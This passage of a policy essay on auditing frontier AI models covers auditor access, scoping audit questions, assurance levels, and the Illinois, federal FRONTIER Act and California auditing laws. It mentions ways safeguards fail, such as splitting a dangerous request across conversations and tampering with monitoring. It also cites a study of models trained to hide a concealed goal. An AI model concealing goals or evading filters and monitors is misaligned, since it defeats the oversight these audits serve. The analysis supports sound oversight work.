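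The team also needs information about the model, such as what the training data covered, how the safeguards work and what the company's own tests found. It must have enough time to design new methods and to repeat tests that fail for minor technical reasons. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluation periods ranging from less than a week, which is what Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to more than 20 working days. Testers with too little time or access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

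Developers reasonably worry that outsiders with this much access could leak trade secrets or misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing these risks with controlled interfaces that let testers analyse the model without receiving its weights, along with accounts that expire, logs of everything the testers do and review rooms on the company's premises. Some of the more ambitious tools for protecting secrets are still too cumbersome to use at scale. Stein and colleagues would add security clearances for grey-box and white-box audits of highly capable models.

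Developers currently decide how much of this access to grant, and Brundage and colleagues report that anything beyond black-box access remains very limited. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose taking that decision away from the developer. Before testing, the auditor would write a plan stating the question and the access it requires, and an oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

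This procedure is sensible, but it would require a regulator without engineers to answer another technical question. Developers will often say that black-box access is enough, and an official who does not know why an auditor might need a model's activations would struggle to dispute that claim.

### How far the argument holds

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe who audits in each regime and do not measure whether the audits work. They assume that a regime works when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. This assumption is plausible, but without testing it, the nine cases cannot show that public auditors make nuclear plants or aircraft safer than private ones would. Nuclear plants may have public inspectors partly because the people with the right skills happened to work in a government department, or because politicians wanted public inspectors. Stein and colleagues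 mention both kinds of explanation. Nine regimes are also too few to separate the effect of one factor from another.

Public inspectors at the NRC recorded 339 cybersecurity deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, and the NRC's Office of the Inspector General judged the inspection programme fundamentally robust. But plant operators complained that different inspectors assessed the same safeguards differently, and the Office's auditors saw such disagreements when they watched an inspection. They blamed guidance that does not explain how to evaluate a safeguard. An AI regulator whose own staff audit against a vague standard should expect the same problem.

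The proxies are rough, and some are odd. The harm rating for medical software comes from a risk-register entry about accidents involving dangerous goods. Long technical standards count as a sign of uncertainty, although an industry may have long standards because it understands its risks well. For information sensitivity, frontier AI gets a provisional "low" because few rules restricted the sharing of such information in 2024. That rating reflects the law at the time and has little to do with how much damage a leak would cause.

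Their scores also leave open how critical frontier AI is. Its average could be anywhere from 1.7, below the power grid, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity, depending on how the industry develops. The recommendation for direct public involvement therefore depends on a judgement that the risks are grave, which the case studies can't establish. That judgement is easy to defend for biological weapons, but for many other risks a regulator could accept the whole method and still conclude that private auditors are sufficient.

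The most important assumption here is that public bodies can build the competence they need. Stein and colleagues say public bodies usually have done so, but concede that niche skills may be hard to get quickly. The experience of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is mixed. In 2026, 17 years after its cybersecurity rule, it had 24 qualified inspectors with about three years' experience on average, and eight of them had less than one. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Cyber Security Inspections at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) had already warned that the NRC would struggle to maintain this expertise.

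In July 2026, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff said cuts to the contractors' budget would limit further training, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Cybersecurity Inspection Program*. If an established regulator with many engineers has this much trouble, a consumer agency should not count on having a team of model testers within a few years.

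### When the most critical audits are the hardest to do

Stein and colleagues would give audits of catastrophic risk to public bodies, but several American laws and bills give them to private auditors. Kalkar and colleagues note that the Illinois law on annual audits names no authority to approve the auditors. The federal FRONTIER Act would have private organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce check every six months that developers are mitigating catastrophic risks. Such audits can still fit Stein and colleagues' allocation if, for example, a private firm checks a developer's records on biological risk, but not if it tests the model's internals for weapons knowledge with no public body involved.

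A regulator could try to avoid the problem by accepting a weaker test. A private auditor with black-box access might still catch a model giving real help with a weapon, which would be a good reason to stop its release. But a model may be dangerous even if the auditor finds nothing, so the regulator should not use such a test to declare a model safe.

The three-step logic already offers publicly appointed experts as an answer, because its first step accepts them on equal terms with public bodies. There is a precedent in financial regulation, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can have an independent expert, called a "skilled person", review a firm at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar panel to review disputed AI findings. The regulator would not need its own laboratory, but it would need to find suitable experts. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of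 qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire, so a formally independent expert may have spent years working with the people whose model is being tested.

Borrowing testers from a government AI institute also fits the allocation, because Stein and colleagues use "public body" to mean whichever government institution is mainly responsible for auditing. They also suggest a mixed team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. The developer's staff could help explain how the model works, but they should have no part in judging the result.

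The FCC's list suggests another arrangement, in which private auditors could run most tests but would have to get guidance from a government institute before signing a finding on certain risks. The institute would then spend its time on the hard cases. This would still require engineers somewhere in government, just as the FCC relies on its own engineering office and laboratory.

These arrangements are more attractive than delegating critical tests to private firms from the start. Stein and colleagues found that in several industries, including aviation and medical devices, public bodies first learned through continued access to information. This led to more standardised guidelines and, over time, more auditing by private firms. Fully delegating the weapons test now would skip that first stage of learning.

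A critical test mainly needs auditors who are independent of the developer and have secure, deep access to the model. Which public body employs them, if any, matters less. So if no government institute will take on a critical test, security-cleared experts appointed by a public body are a good substitute. The regulator should not let the developer choose the tester.

Sometimes neither will be available, or the developer will refuse the access they ask for. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to be able to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that the developer gains nothing by withholding evidence. A regulator that receives such a report should treat the model as untested, however good the rest of the audit looks.

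## What exactly should the auditor be asked to decide?

Scoping an audit means settling, before it starts, what the auditor will examine and what kind of answer will come back. The regulator has six choices to make:

- the question the auditor must answer;
- the criteria, meaning the rule, promise or threshold that the auditor compares the facts with;
- the unit examined, which could be one model, a product built on it or the whole company;
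- the evidence the auditor must collect;
- the assurance level, or how sure the auditor has to be;
- the form of the finding, such as a yes or no, a list of failures, or a statement that the evidence was too thin to judge.

If an agency asks only whether a new model is safe, one audit firm might run a benchmark on the public version and answer yes. Another might read the company's risk register, without testing the model, and also answer yes. An official without technical staff would receive two similar letters and not know that the firms had examined very different things.

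Such an official can still make most of the six choices, because they depend on what the agency wants to do with the answer. The official can start by writing down what the agency would do if the auditor answered "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If the agency would do the same thing in all three cases, the question isn't worth paying an auditor to answer.

### Four questions about one biology model

Consider again the developer that is about to release a model unusually good at biology. Suppose its safety framework makes three promises. The developer will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. It will treat a model as high-risk if the model could give a novice the kind of help that normally comes from a specialist. And it will protect any high-risk model with a filter that blocks dangerous answers, customer identity checks, and staff who watch for misuse.

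The easiest question for an auditor is whether the developer kept these promises. The auditor compares the test and release dates, confirms that the company released the version it tested, reads the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch and interviews the people who switched on the filter. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, say that large accounting firms already know how to audit an organisation against stated controls but don't yet have expertise in frontier models. Specialised evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models and don't certify compliance. The two writers co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a stake in the creation of a new profession. For this question, an accounting firm with one or two technical specialists is probably enough.

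If the auditor finds that a company broke a written promise, a regulator full of lawyers can act immediately, because proving this is ordinary legal work. A finding that the company kept its promises is much less useful, because the promises may have been weak. If the framework promised only one afternoon of multiple-choice questions, the company could comply and learn almost nothing about whether its model could help someone build weapons. A company that faces only this audit also has a reason to promise less next year.

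So the regulator should also ask the auditor whether the tests could have detected the danger. To judge this, the auditor needs the test questions, the transcripts, and a record of which version the testers used and how hard they tried to draw out the dangerous ability. If they tested only a version trained to refuse, they may have missed knowledge that the model has but declines to share. The auditor can also run the company's tests on a model already known to have the ability, perhaps using harmless tasks of similar difficulty in place of the dangerous ones. If the tests miss the ability in that model, they can't be relied on to show that another model lacks it.

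Suppose the model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of 50. If testers make 30 independent attempts, the chance that they see nothing wrong is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. They would need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching the problem at least once. A determined user can keep trying for as long as the company lets them.

An evaluation specialist working with a biologist could answer this detection question without determining whether the model is dangerous. The official who receives the answer doesn't need to know biology to act on it. If the tests had a 55% chance of missing the problem, the agency can order better tests and refuse to count the model as tested until those are done.

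Deciding whether the model actually crosses the danger threshold is harder, because the auditor has to produce a result rather than check someone else's. For biological weapons, this requires the security-cleared specialists and deep access that Stein and colleagues would reserve for public bodies or experts appointed by those bodies. The evidence might include attempts to draw out dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning the model, or a trial in which novices plan harmless laboratory work with and without its help.

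The answer also depends heavily on the threshold's wording. In its definition of catastrophic risk, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to assistance "that is not publicly available". Suppose a model coaches a novice through published methods and corrects mistakes as a patient supervisor would. It may well cross the Illinois threshold, which compares the model with a person, but arguably not the House threshold, which compares it with the public record. Two competent auditors could therefore run the same trial and reach opposite findings. (The Illinois comparison is also less clear in practice, because both laws exclude information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.) The agency can prevent such conflicting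 findings by specifying the comparison in advance.

A threshold finding is useful to a non-technical regulator if the rules specify in advance which safeguards a "yes" triggers. The official would then only have to check that those safeguards are in place. The rules also need a consequence for "can't tell", or developers will learn to prefer that answer.

The most ambitious question is whether the safeguards are adequate. Now the auditor must attack the filter, try to get past the identity checks, find out how quickly staff react to misuse, and ask whether a thief could copy the model's weights and run it with no safeguards at all. That takes a team with several kinds of expertise. Even a perfect team would then have to compare the remaining risk with some acceptable level, and no experiment can reveal how much risk a society ought to accept. (The FRONTIER Act would set that level by weighing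 a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk.)

The regulator should ask the auditor which attackers it considered, how much effort they needed and what weaknesses it found, and should make the overall judgement itself. An official who is told only that the result is "adequate" can only accept or reject that verdict. A more detailed finding would be more useful. In a hypothetical case, the auditor might report that two biology graduates failed to get past the filter in 200 hours each, but that an employee with ordinary access could have copied the weights in a day. Most people can understand that finding and see what to fix first.

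A new agency with no engineers should probably start with compliance and detection. It can enforce findings on both, and auditing both prevents a company from passing just by keeping a worthless commitment. If a government AI institute is willing to help, the agency can use its threshold findings. The agency should postpone adequacy until it has at least one person who can challenge the auditor's conclusions.

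### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state as the first to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits and the duty to have a safety framework both begin a year later, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct to examine.

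The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill that would create two separate duties, an annual compliance audit in section 4(c) and a continuing adequacy assessment in section 5. This comparison uses the version dated 22 July 2026, and the details may change. The bill was introduced on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it waiting in two House committees in September. One of its lead sponsors was still reworking it as of November.

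| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (all have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations) | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| What the auditor decides | Whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties | Whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework | Whether framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate |
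| Auditor | Competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Same | Licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary | Same, unredacted and on request |
| Regulator receives | Redacted report | Redacted report, and apparently a full copy too | Full report, at the same time as the developer |
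| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The first federal compliance audits would be due a year after enactment. The adequacy assessments would start no later than a year after an IVO with capacity for a client first receives a license. In both cases, a company that grew into the category later would have 90 days.

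The reports from the two compliance audits cover nearly the same things. The auditor states whether the developer substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls, and discloses methods, personnel and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Everything in the biology example that falls under keeping promises would fit in such a report.

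The Illinois audit covers slightly more, because it extends to every requirement in the same section of the law. One of them forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made reasonably and in good faith. If a developer tells the public that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, an Illinois auditor would have grounds to ask what that claim was based on, including whether the tests could have detected the danger. It isn't clear that auditors will interpret their job this broadly, and a cautious firm may well decide not to.

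An IVO's report would go much further. It would have to describe the methods used and any limits on the IVO's work, assess adequacy in detail, name every deficiency and recommend corrections. The signatory would certify that the report omits nothing material. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary that includes this opinion. This process suits a regulator that can't judge the fixes itself, because it would receive the IVO's opinion of them.

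The IVO's job would continue between reports. If new information showed that an earlier clean finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to tell the regulator and the developer. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Very large developers would have to undergo both kinds of audit, and the summary they send after an assessment must include the IVO's view on whether they followed their framework. The regulator would therefore get two independent opinions on compliance. It could easily compare them without engineers, and an official could start by asking about any disagreement.

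Illinois gives its regulator much less information. The reports go in redacted form to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. If either asks for the original report, the developer may apply the same redactions. It can black out trade secrets and anything whose publication would threaten cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction. In a biology audit, the sensitive passages are likely to be the ones that explain what went wrong. The agency could therefore learn that the developer departed from its framework without being able to read how.

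Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act is inconsistent about who sees the full compliance report. One clause offers the regulator and the Attorney General the report with redactions, while another requires developers to send the regulator an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication. On the most natural reading, the regulator would see everything, but the Attorney General, who has to bring the case, would not. A regulator without engineers needs the full text even if it can't follow all of it, because it can show the difficult parts to someone who understands them.

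Neither law requires auditors to decide the detection question separately. Under section 5 it would be part of a broad judgement about adequacy, and an annual compliance audit would cover it only if the framework had promised sensitive tests. But the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials set minimum requirements for frameworks. They could require every framework to state the smallest danger its tests would reliably catch, and an ordinary compliance audit would then have to check that statement. Illinois could achieve much the same by amending its list of framework topics.

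If Congress passed the bill in its July form, the Illinois audits might not last long. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing of catastrophic risk, and lists SB 315 among the laws the bill targets.

### How sure the auditor has to be

Two auditors can both answer yes to the same question and deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Each level combines how much time auditors have, how deep their access is and which methods they use.

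| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a given danger | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
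| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; millions of dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | The company has carried out no large training runs in secret | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
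| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose estimates. They recommend at least AAL-1 for every frontier developer and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year if people invested in it, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027.

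In the biology case, an AAL-1 auditor would rely mostly on what the company handed over to find that it kept its promise to test. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the tests and check that customers are using the model the company tested. A regulator that doesn't specify a level should expect the cheaper audit, AAL-1. Illinois requires only that auditors follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although the Malackowskis argue that the profession the law describes doesn't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would leave minimum requirements for IVO assessments to later regulations.

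The levels are convenient for an official who can't draw up a list of technical demands, because each level specifies a whole set of them. But no set will suit every audit. A test for weapons knowledge, for example, may need white-box access for a few weeks. That is much deeper access than AAL-1 provides, but for much less time than an AAL-3 audit takes. For a test like that, the regulator should specify the access it wants as well as the level.

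An agency of lawyers can also make up for some missing assurance. At the two lower levels, an auditor has to assume that the company isn't deliberately deceiving anyone. The agency can't check this technically, but it can have company executives sign the statements the auditor relied on and, where the law allows, prosecute if those statements turn out to be false.

### Examining the company as well as the model

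An auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and each of the four ways they describe could happen to the biology developer:

- The auditor tests the public model, while a drug company uses a customised version without the filter.
- The company loosens the filter a week after the audit, and the finding goes out of date without anyone noticing.
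- The model refuses a dangerous request in one conversation but completes it when somebody splits the work among several.
- The public product is well defended, but the weights sit on a poorly guarded server. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

This is why they would extend an audit to the company's decision-making and its hardware. Hardware matters because records of how a company uses its computers can reveal a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

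Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reach a similar view on a different question, how a law should decide whom it covers. They think it should cover large developers and avoid relying on the properties of particular models. Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly too small to reach a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They argue that any definition based on a model's features will go out of date in this way, whereas a company's spending changes more slowly and is easier for officials to track.

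They also give an example that fits the biology case closely. A developer has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological threats, and an older, weaker model that contains such information. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, and an auditor assigned to only one would miss the danger of using them together. Other risks don't involve a model's properties at all. For example, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or a company could quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop bad launches.

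Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. A model that runs on the developer's own computers is more like the bank's product, since the developer can change it at any time. The comparison is weaker for a model that anyone can download.

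The two papers shouldn't count as independent support for each other, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are also listed as co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their own paper mentions safety auditors as one possible requirement, without endorsing it. They also concede that rules for large companies could be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller ones.

Both laws compared above mix the two approaches. They use training compute to identify frontier models, then revenue or spending to determine which companies must be audited. A covered company's framework must address all its frontier models, and both laws cover internal use. They still leave out the weaker model in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example if it was trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, unless the auditor treats it as part of how the company manages its bigger models.

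The biology audit should therefore assess the company when the question is whether it kept its promises or has adequate safeguards, and an individual model when the question is whether that model crosses the threshold. Somebody has to choose which models to test, so the regulator can require the developer to list every model it has trained or is using, and require the auditor to explain the choice. A regulator can easily spot a missing explanation without any technical training.

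### The breast implants nobody opened

Auditing the whole company can also fail if the auditor studies its procedures but never inspects its products. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe. Under the EU's medical device rules, it needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to check manufacturers. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which examined the design documents and audited PIP's quality system.

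The documents described approved medical silicone, but PIP was filling many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women.

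Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But it had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to determine when a careless notified body must compensate patients.

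So the scope of the audit protected the auditor better than it protected the patients. TÜV Rheinland had to investigate further only if something made it suspicious, and its ordinary checks were unlikely to find anything suspicious while PIP was hiding the evidence. Even a better quality-system audit might have missed PIP's fraud. Opening a few implants or comparing silicone purchases with production would have been much more likely to reveal it.

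The EU changed the scope of audits after the scandal. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, and the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made them compulsory at least once every five years. During these audits, the notified body also had to test a sample of devices, or a sample from the production process, against the approved documents.

A compliance audit of an AI developer is vulnerable in the same way. The company's records may show that it tested version A and put a filter on it, while customers are using version B. The auditor can send dangerous-looking requests through an ordinary customer account, without warning the company, and compare the responses with the ones in the company's report. This is the equivalent of opening an implant. The auditor can also compare the computing power the company used with the models it says it trained, which is the equivalent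 of reading invoices. A non-technical regulator can write both checks into the audit without knowing how to carry them out.

SB 315 doesn't mention surprise checks. It gives the auditor access to necessary materials, but lets the developer restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on site. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to allowing surprise checks. It would let federal officials require an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding, but the developer would still know that the assessment was happening.

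### Auditing duties as broad as "reasonable"

PIP's auditor had a precise standard but didn't check the product against it. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act have lacked a precise standard. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must judge whether the company met each of its duties and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative.

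Some of the duties are specific and easy to check, such as publishing a transparency report or naming a point of contact. Others are very broad. A platform must "diligently" assess the risks it poses to society, including risks to elections and public health, and respond with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An accountant can establish that a risk assessment exists and who approved it. But there was no settled professional standard for deciding whether a change to a recommendation algorithm was a proportionate response to election disinformation.

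Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. Auditors found that companies complied with many duties but not others, and recommended changes. Where the law left a term undefined, auditors could start from the benchmarks that the platform used to monitor its own compliance. This allowed auditors to form an opinion, but it also let the company influence the standard it had to meet. A positive finding on a vague duty might then show little more than that the platform had done what it considered reasonable.

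Auditors declined to reach a conclusion on some duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The Act allows this if they explain why they could not give an opinion. They had an understandable reason to stay out of a live legal dispute, but their refusal left the Commission without an independent finding on some of the matters that worried it most. The Commission has investigators and technical staff who can continue the work without such a finding, but an AI agency with no engineers could not have done so.

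Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act could cause the same problem, since "adequate" is about as broad as "reasonable" and "proportionate". An IVO would have to decide what "adequate" means, and the developer's own measures would be the most readily available standard. The regulations on minimum requirements could prevent this by setting the benchmarks first.

For the biology model, the regulator could replace "Are the safeguards adequate?" with instructions like these:

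- List every version of the model that customers or employees can use, and say which ones you tested.
- State whether the developer completed its promised tests before release, and list every departure from its framework.
- State whether those tests had at least a 95% chance of catching a model that gives dangerous help once in 50 attempts.
- Report how long each team you employed took to get past the safeguards, what skills and access it had, and which teams failed.
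- Repeat a sample of the attempts through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer when.
- For each item, answer yes, no or "not enough evidence", and say what the developer refused to show you.

Someone with technical knowledge would have to help choose the numbers, and a government institute could do that once for all developers. An official with no background in machine learning could then read the answers, see which were missing and decide what to do about them.

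## How can a regulator pick qualified auditors if it cannot judge their work?

Carefully worded instructions help only if the auditor has the skill to follow them, and an agency without technical staff can't judge that skill from the audit itself. It needs other grounds for choosing auditors. The five common ones differ widely in how much the regulator has to know.

| Method | What the regulator does | Expertise it needs | What can go wrong |
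|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Keeps a public list of auditors and what they declare about themselves | Almost none | Incompetent firms register too |
| Credentials | Requires degrees, experience or a professional licence | Enough to choose relevant credentials | The credential covers a different skill |
| Accreditation | Accepts auditors that a specialist body has examined | Enough to choose the specialist body | No suitable body exists |
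| Approval of methods | Reviews the tests and procedures each auditor proposes | A lot, and for each kind of risk | A weak method gets through because the applicant describes it well |
| Results-based licence | Withdraws the licence of an auditor whose clients fail | Enough to measure failure | Failures are too rare to learn from |

A single credential is rarely enough to identify a competent auditor, because frontier auditing requires a combination of skills that few qualifications cover. Someone with a doctorate in virology, for example, may not know how to get information about viruses from a model that tends to refuse such requests.

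A regulator can rely on accreditation, in which people who know the field judge the auditors. Testing laboratories in many industries follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which calls for them to compare their results with other laboratories' where they can, often by testing identical samples. A regulator can rely on the outcome without knowing chemistry. AI has part of such a system. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers firms that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. The standard is useful for governance audits, but a firm could meet it without having tested a model for weapons knowledge.

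### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best-known case for licences that depend on results in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies to those demands. Under their scheme, the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

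For example, the government could set a maximum number of injuries per million kilometres for self-driving cars. One private regulator might demand live data from every car, while another might rely on track tests. Officials wouldn't need to understand either method, because they could count the injuries caused by the cars of each regulator's clients. They could also catch a regulator that attracts clients by being lenient, since its clients' cars would hurt more people.

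The scheme is therefore very attractive to an agency without engineers, as long as failures are common enough to count. Catastrophes from frontier models would be much rarer than car accidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two private regulators each supervise three developers for ten years. Each developer has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe in any year under the careful regulator and a 2% chance under the careless one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 86% for the careful regulator and 55% for the careless one. An official who initially thought a regulator equally likely to be careful or careless would, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only 61% confident that it was careful.

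Officials could count smaller incidents, which happen more often. But a strict auditor may find and report incidents that a lax one would miss, so the better auditor could have the worse record.

Testing the auditors is a more promising way to get feedback. A government AI institute could hide known flaws in a model, give each candidate the same access and time, and count how many flaws each one finds. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a small precedent, in which four teams investigated a model deliberately trained to pursue a concealed goal. Three teams found the goal, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. An official could understand that result without any background in machine learning.

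A regulator would learn more from a month of this kind of exam than from a decade without disasters. The exam has limits, though, because auditors will send their best people to it and planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. The institute would also need new flaws each time. Connecticut's pilot would be a good time for such a comparison, before any auditor has an established business to protect.

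### California's register and its recognised auditors

California has a compulsory register for auditors and a voluntary form of recognition for those with more expertise. Governor Newsom signed both laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026, so earlier commentary saying SB 813 failed is out of date. Both laws put the Government Operations Agency, a general administrative body, in charge. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the source of that bill was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, and the January 2026 version would have set up a specialised AI standards and safety commission. The final law has no such commission.

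From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), so a group that only tests models for dangerous abilities could arguably avoid registering.

To register, an auditor files its contact details, the laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. In the procedure, the auditor must name the standards it uses and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The agency publishes all this with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The law doesn't require the agency to find out whether the methods work.

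The law requires the members of every audit team to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency would mostly learn of a breach from complaints. The agency must let anyone report misconduct online, and auditors may not stop their employees from reporting or punish them for it. For a regulator without engineers, these reporting rules could be the most valuable part of the law. A junior tester knows when her firm has skipped half the tests it described, and she can explain that to the agency in terms a lawyer understands.

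Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. If a model later causes harm, the agency can have experts check whether the auditor should have foreseen it. Each report must list what the auditor didn't assess and any gaps in its access. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

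The law treats accountants separately. A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's standards automatically satisfies the law's independence rules and, if the report covers the required subjects, most of its reporting rules. If the agency finds that a firm in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates, so the state does not have to duplicate a working system of discipline. But the board's expertise is in accountancy, and it may be no better than the agency at recognising a badly designed test of a model.

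Even a register costs money. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the scheme, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency recover reasonable costs through registration fees, which could be high if few firms register.

SB 813 requires more of the agency, which will designate California's own independent verification organisations (IVOs) for their expertise in assessing AI risks. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. In writing its criteria, the agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

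Lawyers can check an auditor's independence by reading contracts and ownership records, but "sufficient technical expertise" is much harder for them to judge. The law tells the agency to consult auditors, universities, companies and others as appropriate, and to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups should help with the criteria, although some of their members work for the companies the auditors will inspect. The law doesn't create a panel to examine individual applicants, so the agency could have good criteria but nobody able to apply them.

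Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but they may want to in case somebody sues over harm from an AI system. In such a lawsuit, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The meaning of that phrase is unclear, according to Mondaq, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. The state agency that recognises auditors therefore has a reason to be slow in granting recognition, because a court could give weight to an audit on the basis of that recognition even though the agency wasn't equipped to tell whether the auditor was any good.

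On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The agency must also have the register working by 1 December 2027, about a year earlier than the law required, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

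The order also convened experts to consider tougher rules, such as making frontier companies host an IVO permanently in their labs (TheWrap, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*). Hadfield was one of the four experts (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Their work led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the November state report that recommends a full system for delegating audits.

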